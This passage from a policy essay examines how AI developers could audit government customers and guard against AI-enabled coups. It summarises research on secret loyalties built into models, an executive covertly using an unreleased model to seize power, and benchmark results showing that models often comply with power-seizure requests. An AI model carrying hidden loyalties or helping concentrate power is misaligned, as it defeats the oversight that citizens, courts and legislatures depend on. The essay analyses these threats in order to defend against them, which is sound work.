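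For this reason, the developer and the agency should agree beforehand on the possible public statements, and on a date for publishing one of them each year. Three would be enough:

- the assessor had sufficient access and found no use outside the published terms
- the assessor had sufficient access and reported a breach to the developer's board
- the assessor did not have sufficient access

None of these sentences reveals an operation. If the developer has announced a publication date and the agency blocks the statement, its absence will be a warning.

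The value of the best of the three would depend on what the assessor examined. Suppose they read 100 tasks chosen at random from a year's logs. If one task in twenty broke the rules, the chance of missing every violation would be less than 1 per cent. If one in a thousand did, it would be about 90 per cent. Random checks can therefore catch a mass surveillance programme but will probably miss an officer who looks up four journalists. To find that officer, the assessor would need to search the logs for particular names and follow up complaints.

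A clean statement also covers only the terms of the contract. If the terms allow any lawful use, an honest assessor could approve a programme that fails the three-part test. And if the agency can copy the model's output into another system, the logs may not cover the use that causes harm. If readers can see the terms, the statement would be good evidence that the customer kept to them.

### Secrecy and the people affected

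Governments have good reasons for some secrecy. When the Oversight Board asked London's Metropolitan Police about its dealings with AI companies, the force would neither confirm nor deny most of what it was asked. It cited national security, investigations and proceedings by public authorities, and the risk of making it harder to prevent crime or catch offenders. A suspect who learns that detectives are searching chatbot records may delete his account. An enemy that knows which model an army uses to read intercepted messages can test the same model until it finds phrasing the model misreads.

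These security arguments apply to disclosing particular cases, methods and versions of a model. They are much weaker against disclosing that a national police force licenses a model, or that its contract forbids scoring people's credibility. Governments also withhold information for reasons unrelated to security. For example, Britain's technology department told the Board that answering its request would cost too much, and did not reply when the Board narrowed the request.

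But nondisclosure makes it harder for people who are harmed to get a remedy. If a woman is detained after a false match, her lawyer won't ask for the logs of an AI system that neither of them has heard of, and the court will treat the match as ordinary police work. If the developer had published even the category of customer and the permitted use, the lawyer would know what to ask for.

The logs also have to exist. Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, warned that American agencies effectively insulate their decisions from oversight if they create no records of their dealings with AI. The usual advice is to delete data early, which protects citizens from the state when the data is their own chats, but an agency that deletes its prompts about a citizen protects itself. A developer should therefore delete consumers' data early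 but require government customers to keep records of any use that affects someone's liberty, benefits or immigration status, and limit who may read them.

The developer can also require the agency to notify the people affected, since the agency knows who they are and the developer usually doesn't. The contract could require a police force to record in the case file that it used a model, and to tell the person once this would no longer harm the investigation, much as OpenAI tells a user when a gag order expires. An asylum office has little reason to wait and should tell applicants at the start.

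Intelligence agencies will rarely agree to tell people that they were surveilled. A contract with an agency could instead name an independent body with security clearances that accepts complaints from people who only suspect surveillance and can search the logs for their names. The body might be allowed to tell a complainant only that it had looked and had corrected any breach it found. If it decided that the developer had contributed to the harm, it could pass on the developer's share of the compensation without telling the developer who the complainant was.

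## Would these frameworks stop AI from helping someone seize or entrench power?

These frameworks would only partly stop AI from helping someone seize or entrench power. A developer that follows the UN Guiding Principles should refuse to help a government track its opponents, because the victims are easy to identify and human rights law protects them. It is less likely to notice a leader who goes department by department, using AI to replace the officials who might disobey. The GNI's principles add little here, since they cover only expression and privacy. A developer should therefore also ask who could refuse an abusive order before the government had the model, and who still could afterwards.

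### When nobody has to obey

A ruler who wants to jail the opposition or cancel an election needs help from many people, who sometimes refuse. In August 1991, KGB commandos in Moscow would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that capable AI could make such helpers unnecessary. The paper describes three dangers. A leader could openly staff the army or civil service with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone who builds the systems could give them a secret loyalty that the systems would act on later. Or a small group could have sole access to unmatched abilities, for instance in hacking or military planning.

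The paper's idea of a coup includes an elected leader staying in office and removing the limits on their power. According to the research reviewed in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), democracies now erode more often through leaders who expand their own powers than through classic coups.

Security forces also restrain a government even when they don't refuse orders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that a government can't do too much harm to the people its soldiers and police come from, because the forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. This restraint depends on the forces having ties to the population, which an automated force doesn't have.

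Some rulers seem to find replacing people with AI attractive. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), the political scientist Seva Gunitsky quotes the head of the Russian broadcaster RT on its artificial news presenters: "They won't get arrested, and the police won't search their homes." They also won't interrupt a broadcast with an anti-war sign, as a Russian television employee did in 2022. Russia's digital development minister has said that AI could replace half of the country's officials.

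There are good reasons to doubt that this will work soon. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, argues that a regime that can surveil its population still needs people to carry out its threats. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* notes that the world's most digitally surveilled population still protests, although surveillance may be suppressing some dissent. Gunitsky adds that a ruler who replaces thousands of officials comes to depend on a few engineers, who could delay an alert or hide a threat without the leadership noticing.

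These objections are strongest for street policing, where a person still has to make the arrest, and weaker for desk work such as drafting charges or reading intercepted messages. A handful of well-paid engineers may also be easier to keep loyal than the 10,000 clerks who would otherwise do that work.

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers forbid help with coups, both in the rules they train into their models and in their government contracts, and let independent teams try to break those rules. Developers should also check models for secret loyalties and share powerful capabilities with several independent bodies, so that no small group has them alone. Governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and make sure that no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

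Hadshar also favours giving several branches of government the best AI, according to a summary of her interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi. A developer that supplies the president's office could act on this by offering the same model, on the same terms, to the courts and to parliament's auditors.

### What political rights cover

Human rights law addresses many ways of seizing or entrenching power. Article 25 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives citizens the right to take part in public affairs, and to vote and stand in genuine, periodic elections. The UN Human Rights Committee's 1996 comment on that article adds that elected representatives must actually exercise governmental power and answer to voters for how they use it. A leader who keeps parliament open but ignores it therefore violates every voter's rights.

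The Covenant also protects peaceful assembly and association, including membership of a political party. A state may restrict these rights only when necessary "in a democratic society" for a purpose such as public safety, and keeping the governing party in office is not such a purpose.

In a genuine emergency, a state may suspend even these rights, under the same strict conditions that apply to privacy. The Committee's 2001 comment on emergencies requires the measures to be exceptional and temporary, with a return to normal as the main objective. A developer can write these limits into its contracts. If a government wants extra surveillance tools after a bombing, the licence could expire when the official emergency ends, and each extension could require a new review. A third extension would be a useful warning, because leaders who want to stay in power often need an emergency to continue.

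Due diligence should catch some uses at the first meeting. For example, six months before an election, an interior ministry might ask for an agent that combines phone locations, donations and social media posts to find out who organises the opposition's rallies. The developer can already identify the victims and the rights at stake, and the ministry would struggle to give a legitimate aim, so the developer should refuse before discussing the price.

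Governments already buy and use such tools. A March 2026 study described in Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) found that 11 African governments had spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance systems. Russian investigators use AI to look for people involved in "extremist" activity, according to The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*. A reviewer who checks how a customer has used the word "extremist" before will often learn enough to decide.

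By refusing a request like this, the developer protects the rights of a few hundred organisers. It also helps to protect a check on the government, because an opposition that can't organise can't win an election.

### What an ordinary assessment may miss

An assessment looks for harm to specific people. This is usually a strength, but it can hide a gradual change in who holds power.

Many uses of AI are acceptable on their own but can be dangerous in combination. One agent might draft legal opinions, another schedule police shifts, and a third monitor civil servants' spending for signs of corruption. Together they could let a president issue a decree, enforce it and identify any official who is slow to carry it out. If a different supplier provides each agent, no supplier's assessment will cover the combination.

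The United Arab Emirates is perhaps the closest real example. Its government plans to move half of its sectors, services and operations to autonomous AI agents within two years, according to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. In the announcement, the government promised that people would come first, and most of the work may well be permits and payments. The plan had 17 partners by late November 2026, Gokulan (2026) reported in *UAE's next AI leap*. Even if each partner's part were carefully assessed, there could still be nobody responsible for assessing the whole plan.

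Harm to an institution may also have no obvious victim at first. If a model takes over the work of a government's legal advisers, the advisers lose their jobs, but nobody else is immediately worse off. The harm comes two years later, when the president wants to dissolve the constitutional court and no adviser is left to object or resign. A reviewer could connect that harm to article 25, but probably wouldn't unless a question on the form prompted it.

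Assessments also deal poorly with a change of government after delivery, as Telenor's assessment did in Myanmar. Project Nimbus could last until 2044, and no one can know who will govern Israel by then. A developer should therefore ask what the worst plausible future government could do with a system, and which parts of it the developer could still withdraw.

Very unlikely catastrophes are harder to assess. If a contract creates a 0.5 per cent chance that a leader ends elections in a country of 40 million people, that is equivalent, on average, to 200,000 people losing their political rights, a far greater harm than most that a reviewer would list. But the 0.5 per cent is a guess, and a reviewer could block any sale by inventing a catastrophe.

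Forecasts don't yet help much. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), a post by the pseudonymous writer nonplus linked to Forethought's newsletter, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people will control the future at about 23 per cent. That figure assumes that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend, and it rests largely on what the writer calls gut estimates. More usefully for developers, the post finds that most of the risk involves a head of government, and that one of the two largest routes is a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company.

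### A government that replaces its lawyers and police analysts

Imagine an elected government with 24,000 prosecutors, ministry lawyers, intelligence analysts, police dispatchers and prison administrators. Over two years, it replaces 18,000 of them with AI agents built on one developer's model. The agents follow every order from anyone with a password issued by the president's office.

A competent human rights reviewer would find plenty to record. A reviewer looking for lost checks on power would add something on every line.

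| What the agents do | What a rights reviewer would record | What the second reviewer would add |
|---|---|---|
| Draft criminal charges | Wrongful or biased charges; a prosecutor should sign each one | Prosecutors can no longer stall a political case by declining to prepare it |
| Certify that decrees are legal | Probably little, because no victim is identifiable yet | No lawyer can withhold approval or resign in protest |
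| Send police to incidents and track them | Risks to privacy and of excessive force | Officers who hesitate become visible at once |
| Keep the official files | Data leaks, and errors that people can't correct | Fewer witnesses can tell a court or a newspaper what happened |

The first reviewer would probably recommend bias testing, an appeals process, and fair treatment of the dismissed staff. These conditions are sensible, but a government could meet all of them and still end up with one office controlling the state apparatus.

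A rough calculation shows how much protection the old staff gave. If an illegal order needs 200 people to carry it out, and each independently has a 2 per cent chance of refusing or leaking it, the chance that at least one does so is about 98 per cent. If the agents reduce the number needed to 10, the chance falls to about 18 per cent. Real officials influence one another, and one refusal may not stop an order, but a single leak can alert a judge or the press.

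The agents could refuse too, if the developer trained them to, but today's models don't refuse reliably. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models with requests for help in taking power from others. The models refused 13.8 per cent of these requests when an individual would lose power and 41.3 per cent when a whole society would. Some models hardly ever refused. The requests named no illegal means and the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning, so the figures don't show how an agent would respond to a plainly illegal order, but they do suggest that a developer shouldn't assume it would refuse.

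Even a 41 per cent chance of refusal would protect people less than it seems to, because 18,000 copies of one model will tend to make the same decision, whereas any one of thousands of officials might object. If the president's staff find a wording that gets one copy to comply, it will probably work on all the copies.

Testing before delivery can help. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) uses 96 requests in eight categories, including election manipulation, military coups and the suppression of opponents. A developer could run a similar set on the exact version it plans to sell, but it would also need to test sequences of orders that each look routine.

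The second reviewer would also want to change the design. The government could keep human lawyers to certify decrees and human commanders to approve mass arrests. The courts could automatically receive a copy of the agents' logs, so the president's office couldn't withhold them. Orders that affect elections or judges could require approval from two branches of government.

Buying from several suppliers would help only if one supplier's system can fail without the others failing too. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* argues more generally that dividing power is useful only if no single coalition can disable every route to recovery. Models from three developers don't meet this condition if they all run in one data centre that the interior ministry controls.

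These safeguards have a drawback, because officials who can block an illegal order can also block a legitimate one. Gunitsky describes a Chinese anti-corruption system that compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. An AI agent that can't be bribed may be an improvement for someone who used to pay a clerk for every permit.

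### The developer's own power

A developer that takes on the job of preventing coups also gains power. If it decides which orders a government's 18,000 AI agents will refuse, it has more influence over that state than most ministers do. An unelected company has a weak claim to that role, so it should publish the rules and let the country's courts and legislature examine them.

Foreign governments already depend on American developers to some extent. According to Gunitsky, OpenAI and Oracle will operate a giant data centre in Abu Dhabi. He also reports that a US export-control order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models. He says the company shut both models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June. A ministry that had replaced its staff with those models would have been unable to do its work during the shutdown.

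The people who run an AI developer could also use its best model for themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a hypothetical executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to the company's next model before anyone outside has it and begins using it to consolidate power. The UN Guiding Principles clearly apply, because the company would be causing the harm itself. But due diligence relies on somebody telling the reviewers about a planned activity, and the executive and researchers would keep this one secret.

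In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) warned that the leading company could gain unprecedented power if AI begins to speed up AI research. She noted that the top few companies are within months of one another, which limits what any could do alone. In nonplus's estimate, routes that involve only an AI company's leader add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because the company's own government can see it becoming too powerful and stop it. The government would no longer provide that check if it were the company's partner.

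The simplest precaution is for the company to treat itself as one of its riskiest customers. It could log all internal use of its strongest model, including the chief executive's, require two people from different departments to approve any removal of safeguards, and let outside assessors look for secret loyalties.

### A wider assessment or a separate test?

One way to address these gaps is to widen the rights assessment. Severity already covers how many people a harm affects and how hard it is to undo, and the end of free elections would score near the maximum on both. The right at stake is the Article 25 right to vote in genuine elections. The OECD warns that systems which are harmless in isolation can become dangerous together. UNDP's guide for companies in conflict areas is a particularly good precedent because it adds a question about the conflict as a whole to the usual assessment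 of harm to individuals.

This approach also makes the developer's position easier to defend. The developer can cite a treaty that most governments have ratified, but there is no agreed list of checks and balances. A British prime minister with a large majority faces fewer formal obstacles than an American president, and a test written by an American developer might treat that as a warning sign.

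The main argument for a separate test comes from how reviewers behave. Nokia and Ericsson assess one deal at a time. Reviewers also tend to find only what their questions cover, as Microsoft's first review showed, and the usual questions don't cover who can still say no. Anthropic's limit on surveillance seems to come more from Dario Amodei's fear of totalitarianism than from any rights assessment.

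The people who worry about these two kinds of harm also rarely work together. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four open letters on AI governance. A letter on human rights had 84 signatories, mostly from the Global Majority, while one on the pace of AI development had 1,386 from frontier AI companies. All four called for independent oversight, but relatively few people signed more than one.

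A short separate test inside the same review is probably the best arrangement. The same panel would then see both sets of answers. It could limit the test to armies, police forces, intelligence agencies, prosecutors, election authorities and the offices of heads of government, since otherwise every council that automates its parking fines would have to take it. The reviewers would need to answer only a few questions:

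- Does the system replace people who could lawfully refuse an order?
- Could one person or office direct all of it?
- Would a court or parliament learn what it did without the government's help?
- What other AI does this government already have, and what could it do with all of it together?
- Could a new government restore the old arrangement within a year?

No developer is known to have applied such a test to a government customer, so there is no record of whether it would change a decision. Martorell and colleagues note that Anthropic and OpenAI have rules against models helping to concentrate power illegitimately or erode civic participation. But those rules govern how a model responds, so a sales team could comply with them without asking about the customer's other systems.

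A failed test also can't stop a determined government. The Pentagon has already deployed dozens of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, according to Schneier on Security's *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*. A scholar of corporate responsibility argues in Talking Points Memo's *Anthropic's Fight With the Pentagon* that companies owe duties to the whole democratic constitutional order, including a duty to warn. For a developer, this could mean telling a parliamentary committee that a ministry had asked for agents that never refuse an order. The warning need not reveal operational secrets, and it would reach legislators while they still had the power to act.
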